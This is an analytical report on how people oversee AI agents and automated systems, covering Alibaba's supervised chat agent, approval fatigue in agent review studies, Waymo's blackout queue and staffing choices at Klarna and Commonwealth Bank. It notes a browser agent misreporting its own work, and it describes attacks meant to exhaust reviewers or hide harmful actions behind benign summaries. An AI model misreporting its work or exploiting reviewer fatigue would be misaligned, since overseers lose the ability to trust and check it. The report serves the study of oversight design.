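The improvement in ordinary chats is harder to explain. Supervising operators switched away from an ordinary chat slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds, out of more than 200, on other things during it. Wang and colleagues infer that the agent freed some of the operators' attention for these customers. They may be right, but six seconds is a small difference, and the higher rating may have other causes that the researchers didn't measure.

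### Four courses that a supervised chat could take

Wang and colleagues then asked when a takeover helps. They divided 11,069 of the agent's chats into four categories by who or what triggered the escalation, if anything. They paired each chat with one that an operator in the experiment's other group had handled from the start. The paired chats concerned similar problems and began with similar first messages, and the customers and operators had similar histories.

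| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4, not significant | −0.007, not significant |
| Software escalated because of the customer's emotions | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| The operator took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2, weak evidence | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6, not significant | −0.858 |

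The changes in chat length again differ from the paper's figures. Wang and colleagues report that chats the agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter, but a coefficient of −0.646 means that they were about 48% shorter. The coefficient of +0.408 for emotional escalations means that they were about 50% longer, not 40.8%.

In 2024, a person took over in almost two thirds of the supervised chats, so the agent still relied heavily on people. The takeover worked when the agent had only run into a problem it couldn't solve. These customers spent longer in the chat, but they gave about the same ratings as if a person had served them from the start.

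Emotional escalations had the worst outcomes. They also came late, when the customer was already thoroughly annoyed, whereas technical escalations and unprompted takeovers mostly came early. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters more than whether a person or a program triggers the escalation. Their evidence is stronger for repeat contact than for ratings. Emotional escalations and unprompted takeovers differ by 9.2 percentage points in repeat contact, well beyond what chance would explain, but by only 0.4 points in ratings, with a standard error of roughly 0.26, so the ratings difference could easily be chance.

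If we multiply each group's change in rating by its share of chats, the four results add up to about −0.45, close to the overall change of −0.412. Chats with no alarm and no operator takeover account for two thirds of that total. The emotional escalations account for less than a fifth because the group was small, although its customers were very unhappy.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in these chats to the agent's style, because repeat contact didn't increase. Customers may have found the agent cold, but some may have received a correct answer they disliked or an incorrect one they didn't bother to dispute. Neither monitoring program can detect a wrong answer if the customer politely accepts it and leaves.

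### Did the operators give up?

To find out why emotional escalations went badly, Wang and colleagues measured what operators did after taking over. Operators sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional cases, versus about 10 in both other kinds of takeover. A language model classified operators as proactive, for example because they explained something unasked, in 44% of emotional escalations and about 57% of the others. Operators also asked fewer useful questions and offered slightly worse solutions in emotional cases, though they showed just as much empathy.

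The researchers explain this as learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up when effort has seemed pointless. They suggest that an operator who takes over a chat with a furious customer decides it can't be saved and does the minimum.

The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. The differences in response time (21 seconds in emotional escalations, 20 in technical ones) and in the number of exchanges after takeover are within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues also point out that operators contributed only 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, compared with 65% in technical ones, but this is largely because operators took over later in emotional cases. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that customers had about seven exchanges with the agent before takeover in emotional cases and about three in technical ones. After seven exchanges,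 an operator may ask fewer questions because the customer has already answered them.

Either explanation would favour an earlier takeover. If operators are giving up, Alibaba might also pay them for rescuing difficult chats, but more pay won't help if there is little left for them to do.

### What the random assignment can and cannot prove

The experiment assigned the agent to operators at random, so the drop of 0.412 in the agent's chats is very probably an effect of the agent and its supervision together. But chats did not become emotional at random, and Wang and colleagues formed the four groups after seeing how the conversations went. Matching on the first message can only partly correct for that, since many people open with little more than a greeting.

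In an invented example, one customer in ten gives every service a 2, everyone else gives a 4, and the agent has no effect on any rating. If the monitoring program flags exactly the difficult customers, the emotional group's average rating is 2. The matched chats contain the usual mix of customers, because the start of a chat doesn't reveal who is difficult, so they average 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. The comparison then shows a loss of 1.8 points that the agent did not cause.

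Some of the emotional group's loss of 0.928 is probably of this kind. These customers' first messages were already slightly more negative than those of their matched counterparts, although the difference could be due to chance. They also seem to have been more willing to give ratings, since customers rated 23% of the chats in this comparison, compared with 16% in the other three. Customers angry enough to rate a chat are not typical of the whole group.

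The same bias should instead raise the ratings of chats without an escalation, because removing the difficult customers leaves those who are easier to please. In the invented example, these chats would be rated 0.2 points higher than the matched chats, but the actual ratings were 0.858 points lower. The agent may therefore have lowered the ratings of these chats by even more than the table shows. The result for the technical group is encouraging for a similar reason, since its customers probably had harder problems than their counterparts but were equally satisfied in the end.

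The comparisons also use few ratings, because customers rated only 17% of chats. The result for emotional escalations is based on 446 ratings and the result for unprompted takeovers on 418, with matched chats included in both counts. As the τ-bench studies showed, ratings also don't measure whether the agent followed the business rules.

Alibaba could test the timing directly by randomising when the alarm is raised. In half of the agent's chats, the program would call an operator at the first sign of irritation, and in the other half it would wait as it does now. Comparing all chats in both halves, including those without any alarm, would remove the problem of forming groups afterwards. The trial would also be useful because the agent is two years old. Newer models may well annoy customers less, but the 2024 data can't show by how much.

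### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The idea that automation makes the remaining human work harder is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983) drew on research in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators therefore get an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks and lose the easy ones that kept them in practice.

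Bainbridge identified several difficulties that follow from this. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be a beginner again by the time she has to step in. Yet she needs more skill than normal, because she steps in when something unusual has happened. She also needs to know what is going on. In manually controlled plants, operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator on Taobao who takes over a chat with an angry customer has no time to prepare and must read seven exchanges while the customer waits.

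Bainbridge cited 1950 experiments by Norman Mackworth indicating that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

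The most fundamental difficulty is that when a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people, an operator can't check in real time whether each decision is right. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is only partly true of a refund desk, where an operator can't follow six hundred decisions an hour but can open one order and see that the driver left the parcel at a pick-up point.

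Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process can't be recovered. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a language model in a failing chat stays polite and keeps answering, so the conversation looks normal at a glance. In the chat about the incomplete refund, the agent told a customer whose refund was 55 short that there was no problem, yet a language model that scored each exchange never rated the customer's irritation above 2 out of 5. An alarm triggered by anger could miss such a case entirely. An alarm that compares the refund with the price paid would be more likely to catch it.

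In the Alibaba trial, programs triggered about four in five of the escalations, which suggests that operators with three chats open noticed few of the failures on their own. The trial provides no evidence on whether operators' skills fade, because it lasted only seventeen days and operators still handled more than nine tenths of all chats themselves. Their success with technical problems may depend on that daily practice.

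*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisits Bainbridge's paper using case studies from three fields and concludes that the ironies remained although technology had become faster and more reliable. Better technology can even make them worse, because operators who seldom have to intervene get less practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

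### How well people check what agents do

Most recent studies of people overseeing agents involve programmers and office workers. They describe two closely related problems. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a system's output without enough independent checking. Approval fatigue means that someone who answers many approval requests stops reading them.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it cites the test to justify replacing its programming agent's requests for approval with an automatic check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, once in each session, replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.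 The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than programmers at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its check works. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect from fatigue. The testers also added little to the software, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed.

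Users of Claude Code accept 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They may also reject a safe plan just because they prefer another, but a plan does give them something they can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A refund desk could make the same mistake by asking an operator to approve "close case 4417" without telling her that this leaves a customer £240 short.

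A visible failure makes people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. When a fault passed the automatic checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. They were confident that the code met the requirements in 79% of the missed cases that they rated. They fixed half of these hidden faults if the previous task had failed visibly, but one in eleven if a task with correct code had come in between. The last figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the real drop may be smaller.

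Confidence is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and a better display may raise confidence without justification. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with twelve people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping basket, and the participant believed this although the basket contained two. The researchers then designed a clearer summary that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster, but their verdicts were not noticeably more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's procedure had looked reasonable.

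The order in which an operator sees information also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The shop could show its operator the carrier's record and the customer's complaint before the agent's recommendation. Each case would take her longer, but she would make the decision herself instead of just confirming the agent's.

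We can't infer from these findings how many wrong refusals a refund operator would catch, because a programmer can run the code again, whereas an operator often has to ask a customer or a carrier. But the findings do contradict the idea that more human review is always safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with a model of tiring reviewers, not an experiment on people. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 200 risky requests in a shift and 20 of them are wrong. An operator who reviews all 200 grows tired and catches only 30% of the wrong ones, which is six. If software sends her just the 30 most suspicious requests, 12 of which are wrong, and she catches 90% of these, she stops about eleven. But if the software selects badly and only five of the 30 are wrong, she stops at most five, fewer than if she had reviewed all 200.

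Dishonest customers could exploit fatigue as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. It also describes a more demanding kind of review on Amazon's agent platform, which can hand an action back to a person to change its details or add information, as well as approve or reject it.

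Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can stop reading long before anything fails, and a company may not notice because approvals keep arriving as usual. The company could find out by planting a few wrong decisions among the real ones, as Anthropic did. It would have to make sure no planted decision reaches a customer. It should also tell its operators about the tests in advance, since Bainbridge cautioned that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system.

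### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

The operators in Alibaba's trial both supervised the agent and handled ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues compare this with an arrangement in which some operators only supervise the agent and others only handle ordinary chats. They expect dedicated supervisors to notice an irritated customer sooner and to step in more willingly, but these supervisors would get out of practice with ordinary problems and spend their days with customers the agent has already failed to help. Operators who do both jobs stay in practice but may step in too late. The researchers conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect.

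They count the higher ratings in ordinary chats as an advantage of mixed roles. The trial doesn't quite support that, because it compared operators who had an agent with operators who didn't, and included no specialists. If specialists took over all the supervision, the other operators would also be free of the agent's chats, and their customers might benefit just as much. That would depend on how many people the company moved to supervision.

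The emotional burden on specialists might also be smaller than it sounds. In the trial, emotional escalations made up only 13% of the chats that operators took over, and most takeovers concerned a technical problem. That could change as agents improve, because an agent that solves more technical problems itself would leave operators with a larger proportion of angry customers.

Skill is a stronger reason for mixed roles. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or at least practise on a simulator. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, skilled programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were tiny, with seven skilled programmers and six beginners, but it makes sense that someone who knows the work is better at spotting mistakes in it. A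 specialist who has only supervised agents might never learn what a carrier means by "delivered".

Attention is the stronger argument for specialists, since an operator can't follow a worrying chat while she types answers in two others. But a company could instead have each operator supervise the agent for half an hour with no other work, then spend the next few hours on her own chats. That would keep her in practice, let her give the agent her full attention, and spread the angry customers over the whole team. It resembles the rotation between tasks in the composite coal team, whose members coped better when conditions got worse. Nobody appears to have tested it with AI agents. The half-hour limit also comes from experiments in which almost nothing happened, so a company would have to find its own interval.

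If Alibaba pays operators only by the number of chats they supervise, an operator loses income when she spends ten minutes on an upset customer, whatever her role. Alibaba could extend the quality bonus to chats that operators take over, but it would have to adjust for how angry the customer was before the takeover. Otherwise operators would learn to avoid the angriest customers.

Any rota also depends on requests for help arriving at a fairly steady rate. It fails when many agents need a person at the same moment, as Waymo's driverless cars did during a blackout in San Francisco.

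## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: when many agents ask for help at once

The agent in this case is a driving system, not a language model. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its riders, vehicles and remote operators correspond to the customers, agents and employees at a support desk. In both, the agent does most of the work and a small group of people helps when it is unsure. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco caused so many vehicles to ask for help at once that the operators could not keep up.

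### How a vehicle asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones are in an unusual pattern. The vehicle asks a remote operator which lane the cones close. The operator sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the vehicle has detected, and can rewind the video before answering. In harder cases, the operator can tell the vehicle to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

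The car's software keeps control of the driving throughout and can delay or reject the operator's advice, for example if a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that operators wait in a shared pool for requests from any vehicle, rather than watching particular cars. Each operator answers a request, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Most of the time, the car resolves the question itself before anyone replies.

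The software can reject an operator's advice, but this does not always prevent an error. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an operator gave the car wrong information.

When a traffic light has no power, Waymo's cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, as human drivers must. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from an operator that it can go and waits for an answer, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. The company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days after the blackout. The check had worked in smaller outages.

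### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, as Fortune reported. Waymo's filing gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 noon | Some traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross these junctions without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
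| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and has its cars park or return to the depot |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* puts the start of the outages at 1:09 p.m., about an hour after Waymo's first dark traffic signals. The reason for the suspension is also slightly unclear. Waymo attributes it to road conditions, but Mayor Daniel Lurie, quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), said he had heard that cars were blocking emergency vehicles and had called Waymo's chief executive to get them off the streets.

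Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to have confused stops with vehicles. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars, about sixty.

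Waymo also reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so there were at least four crossings for every long stop. However, it does not say how many of those crossings came after an operator's answer, so the figure can't show how well the cars would have managed without help.

These figures also don't measure the harm, because a few stops mattered far more than the rest. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline.

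Information about the evening came out slowly. Experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo called the number of stalled vehicles a trade secret at a conference with the regulator on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo published the number of stops. It still does not disclose how often its cars ask for help, and the six other companies that Markey questioned did not disclose this either. Outsiders therefore cannot check Waymo's account of the backlog in detail.

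Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one operator for every 43 vehicles, although not all of them are on the road at once. Waymo has not said how many operators were working on the evening of the blackout.

### A queue with twelve operators

An invented example shows how a well-staffed team can fail within minutes. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer. The average number of busy operators is

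1,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8.3.

Twelve operators are enough, because together they can answer 12 × 120 = 1,440 requests an hour, well above the 1,000 that arrive. If the requests are independent and some take longer than others, the average wait is under two seconds, according to a standard formula from queueing theory.

Now the power fails and each car sends ten requests an hour. The operators can still answer only 1,440 of the 10,000, so the backlog starts to grow by 8,560 an hour. It can't grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. If *Q* cars are waiting, the others send 10 × (1,000 − *Q*) requests an hour, and the queue stops growing when this equals what the operators can answer:

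10 × (1,000 − *Q*) = 1,440, so *Q* = 856.

At that point only 144 cars are still moving, and each request takes about 36 minutes. The fleet reaches that point quickly, with nearly 700 cars standing still after ten minutes. The operators are still answering each question as fast as before, and every car is following its instructions.

The team can't foresee this from its average workload, because one such hour in a year raises the annual average only from 1,000 requests an hour to 1,001. Calculating chance variation as if requests were independent also understates the risk when escalations are correlated, meaning that many agents ask for help for the same reason. That calculation gives the hourly number a standard deviation of about 32, which makes the team's spare capacity of 440 look excessive.

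A company can become more vulnerable to a blackout as its fleet grows. Chance fluctuations in hourly requests shrink relative to the total, from about 3% with 1,000 cars to 1% with 10,000, so a manager who plans for these fluctuations can employ fewer operators per car. But a blackout still multiplies the requests from every car it reaches, and the larger fleet has fewer spare operators per car to handle them.

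Waymo's staffing looks more generous than the example. At 30 seconds a request, 70 operators could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or about ten for each of the 829 cars. If a similar number were on duty that evening, the cars must have sent requests more often than that, answers must have taken longer, or too few operators were free. Waymo trains and certifies its operators for specific kinds of request, so some may not have been able to help.

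### Tight coupling and a failure of management

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties make serious accidents unavoidable in some systems. Interactive complexity means parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily understand at the time. Tight coupling means one step follows another quickly, with no slack, so a local problem spreads before anyone can stop it.

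The Waymo cars in San Francisco were tightly coupled, because a car that waited at a junction held up the traffic behind it, including other Waymo cars. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order. He suspects that this is hard for a company whose software treats each car as independent. An operator who answers one car at a time may not see that the whole district is stuck.

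The blackout also involved some complexity, since it affected the signals, Waymo's depots and, indirectly, its hotline. But the central connection was easy to understand, because Waymo had written the rule that made cars ask for help at dark signals and knew how many operators it had. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that this was not a rare case because "California loses power all the time." Waymo could have loosened the coupling in advance by having the cars wait somewhere else. Perrow's view that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents whatever their managers do would therefore excuse Waymo too easily.

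Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many requests at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The filing supports him on the last point, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.

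Smith puts more of the blame on the design of the cars. Under the industry's classification of automated driving, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without human help, whereas a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, is arguably only level 3. Koopman is right that adding operators or stopping earlier would have helped. But the harm from a slow answer depends on where the car waits for it, and Waymo's engineers decided that long before the blackout.

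### Five remedies compared

The obvious remedy is **spare staff**, and Cummings argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should require backup operators for catastrophic failures. In the invented example, the company would need at least 84 operators instead of 12 to keep up with the surge, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could keep them on call, but the queue fills in ten minutes, which leaves little time to summon them. Waymo told the city that it had improved its ability to add staff in major incidents, but gave no numbers. Extra staff also can't help if the connection to the cars fails, as it might in an earthquake.

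**Fewer requests** cost less. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that cars there no longer need to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights. In the example, removing nine requests in ten would bring the load back to normal. But the cars would lose a check when the streets are most unusual. During the blackout, police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions, and a car would be wrong to treat such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop. The change is reasonable if the cars rarely needed the confirmation, but Waymo has not published how often operators told a car not to go.

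**A safe waiting state** reduces the harm the queue does without shortening it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if no operator responds, for whatever reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In the example, 856 cars would still be waiting, but at the kerb instead of in the junction. According to Waymo's letter, its cars can pull over if they lose contact with the operators. On 20 December, however, many cars apparently still had a connection but no answer, so they stayed where they were. A time limit would cover both cases. After perhaps 30 seconds without an answer, a car would clear the junction and look for somewhere to stop. This is harder in a dense city than on a freeway, because the kerb may be full, hundreds of cars may be looking for a space at once, and each car has to be able to leave the junction safely without the confirmation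 it asked for.

**Priority rules** determine which requests wait. If one request in twenty is urgent, the surge in the example begins with 500 urgent requests an hour, and twelve operators can answer all of them within seconds, while the other requests wait a little longer. But the software has to recognise which requests are urgent, and it may not detect that a car is holding up an ambulance three vehicles back. Firefighters and dispatchers know this, so they need a line separate from the cars' queue. Waymo says it has since set up a triage system and given its hotline staff more training.

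**Early suspension** reduces the number of cars that can request help. If each car makes ten requests an hour, twelve operators can support 144 cars, so the company would have to take most of the fleet off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and offers fewer rides when they are overloaded. Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. That alert might have gone off shortly after 5 p.m., but probably not in the quiet hours before that. Suspension also leaves people who rely on taxis with fewer ways to get home, and the city's rail services were already running a reduced timetable that evening. The cars must still cross dark junctions on the way to the depot, which is why Waymo brought them back in waves.

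A safe waiting state seems the most important of the five, because it still works when the others fail. An alert may come too late, spare operators may be out of reach, and a blackout map doesn't help in an unmarked flood. But a waiting state can't replace the others, because riders would still be sitting in parked cars until somebody answered.

California's new rules rely mainly on communication and on suspending service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to order their fleets out. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight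 and enforcement requirements*. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet if public safety requires it.

The 30-second rule applies to calls from emergency services, not to requests from the cars. The department's announcement mentions standards for training and licensing remote operators, but no limit on how long a car may wait for one. Koopman and Cummings would go further and require additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, to make companies show that they can handle a large-scale failure. A size threshold is sensible because a shared cause produces more requests in a larger fleet. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety issue that the utilities commission needed to address in its current rule-making.

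### The same surge at a support desk

A support desk can have a surge of the same kind. Suppose a carrier's scanners malfunction one afternoon and record 5,000 undelivered parcels as delivered. The shop's agent notices that what customers say doesn't match the records and escalates every dispute. Operators who easily manage a normal day are soon hours behind, however well each of them handles the cases she takes over. An alert for a sudden rise in escalations about one carrier would help this shop, much as Waymo's new alert would have helped in the blackout.

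The shop has to choose a safe waiting state too. If the agent closes a case when nobody answers, or lets the deadline for a refund pass, the customer loses money because of the queue. A better default is to keep the case open, pause the deadline and tell her when to expect a reply. Most disputes can wait this way, and unlike a car stopped in the road, they don't block anyone else. But waiting is dangerous if a thief has access to her account, so such cases need priority and perhaps an immediate account freeze.

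The shop has an advantage because it can settle many disputes with one decision. Once an operator has confirmed the fault with the carrier, she can have the agent refund all the affected orders, whereas clearing a junction means moving cars. But customers who wait for an answer tend to contact the shop again by chat, email and phone. The queue in the car example could not exceed 1,000 because each car sent only one request at a time. The shop's queue has no such limit unless its software recognises repeated messages and adds them to the original case.

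The most important difference is that Waymo's cars detected their own uncertainty, whereas the agent in the coffee-machine case relied on the carrier's record and asked nobody. Such an agent would refuse all 5,000 refunds without escalating any, so the shop would also have to count refusals by carrier.

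## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: dividing work between agents and staff

Waymo's shortage of operators lasted one evening, but a company that gives its routine customer service to an agent has to decide how many employees to keep over the coming years, often based on how much the agent handles. The Swedish payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both made this decision publicly, and both later admitted a mistake.

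### Klarna's figures, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced the first month's results of a support assistant built on OpenAI's models. Klarna reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). It also reported that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with a person, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. OpenAI posted the same claims on its site, and Fortune (2024) added that Klarna expected a benefit of $40 million. None of this is independent evidence, since OpenAI was the supplier and Fortune relied on Klarna's figures.

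The figure of 700 is hard to reproduce. If 700 people had split the 2.3 million conversations, each would have handled about 3,300. At 11 minutes per conversation, that is about 600 hours of work in a month with about 160 working hours, so each person would have needed nearly four chats open all the time. The 11 minutes may have included waiting, or the assistant may have held many conversations that no employee would have had. The drop from 11 minutes to 2 may also compare different cases, because the employees' average includes the hard problems that the assistant passes on.

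In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки* reports that he wanted customers to know they could always reach a person. Klarna had started a pilot with two support workers, who work from home and log in when the company needs them, much as Uber drivers do. It still expected its total staff to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year.

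The assistant's workload kept growing. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that it now did the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In February 2026, he predicted that Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. He plans to get there by not replacing the roughly 20% of employees who leave each year, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports that operating costs grew 16%, much more slowly than the business, and that net income was $9 million. These company-wide results don't show what the assistant contributed or how well it serves customers.

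Klarna reversed its hiring policy for support staff, and Siemiatkowski withdrew his earlier view of costs, but the company continued to automate. By its own count, the assistant's work grew by 22% between the two announcements, and the company planned to go on shrinking. "Correction" therefore describes the change better than the reversal presented in articles such as IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. The analyst Kate Leggett, quoted by GPA, complained that Klarna had "overpivoted on their AI strategy", which also implies going too far in a direction that may be right.

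How far quality fell is unknown. Klarna itself made both the 2024 claim that customers were equally satisfied and the 2025 admission that quality had suffered. The admission deserves more weight because it was embarrassing, although Siemiatkowski was promoting a new kind of service at the time.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put a voice bot on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. It asks callers what they need and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot also checks callers' identities and tells them their balances. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs.

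Even if the bot did cut calls by 2,000 a week, that is too few to account for 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 employees work 1,710 hours, so each call would have had to take 51 minutes. If an identity check or a balance enquiry takes as long as ten minutes, 2,000 calls add up to 333 hours, or about nine jobs. The bank may have counted other savings. But it had roughly 3,000 call-centre workers, so the reduction was less than one call per worker per week, and a slight rise in demand would cancel it out.

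Demand did rise, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. Employees told the union that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. The union called the bank's claim of falling call volumes a lie, but both sides could have been right. If the bot saved staff 2,000 calls a week while customers made 5,000 more, staff would still have had 3,000 more calls to answer.

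The union also objected to how the bank had consulted it. In *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, it complained that the bank had offered no evidence for the 2,000 calls, had not explained how it chose the 45 roles and would not share its health and safety risk assessment. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job or leave with a payment. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the *Australian Financial Review*, reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased. The union said management had failed to consider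 that the rise in calls would last for months.

The Commission does not appear to have published a finding about call volumes, so the public record is limited to the two sides' accounts. In a separate dispute about technology jobs, the Commission required answers. The Finance Sector Union reports that a review by the bank then confirmed that jobs in India were replacing two of the roles it was cutting in Australia.

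The mistake about the 45 jobs came to light because the staff answering the phones could contradict the bank's figure and had a union that could act on what they knew. Under joint optimisation, the bank would have involved them in the calculation before the announcement.

The bank has since automated far more. By May 2026, its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. That is the bank's own figure, and it may include customers who gave up. In July, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who had handled the bank's chats for Nutun, a Johannesburg contractor, had lost their jobs.

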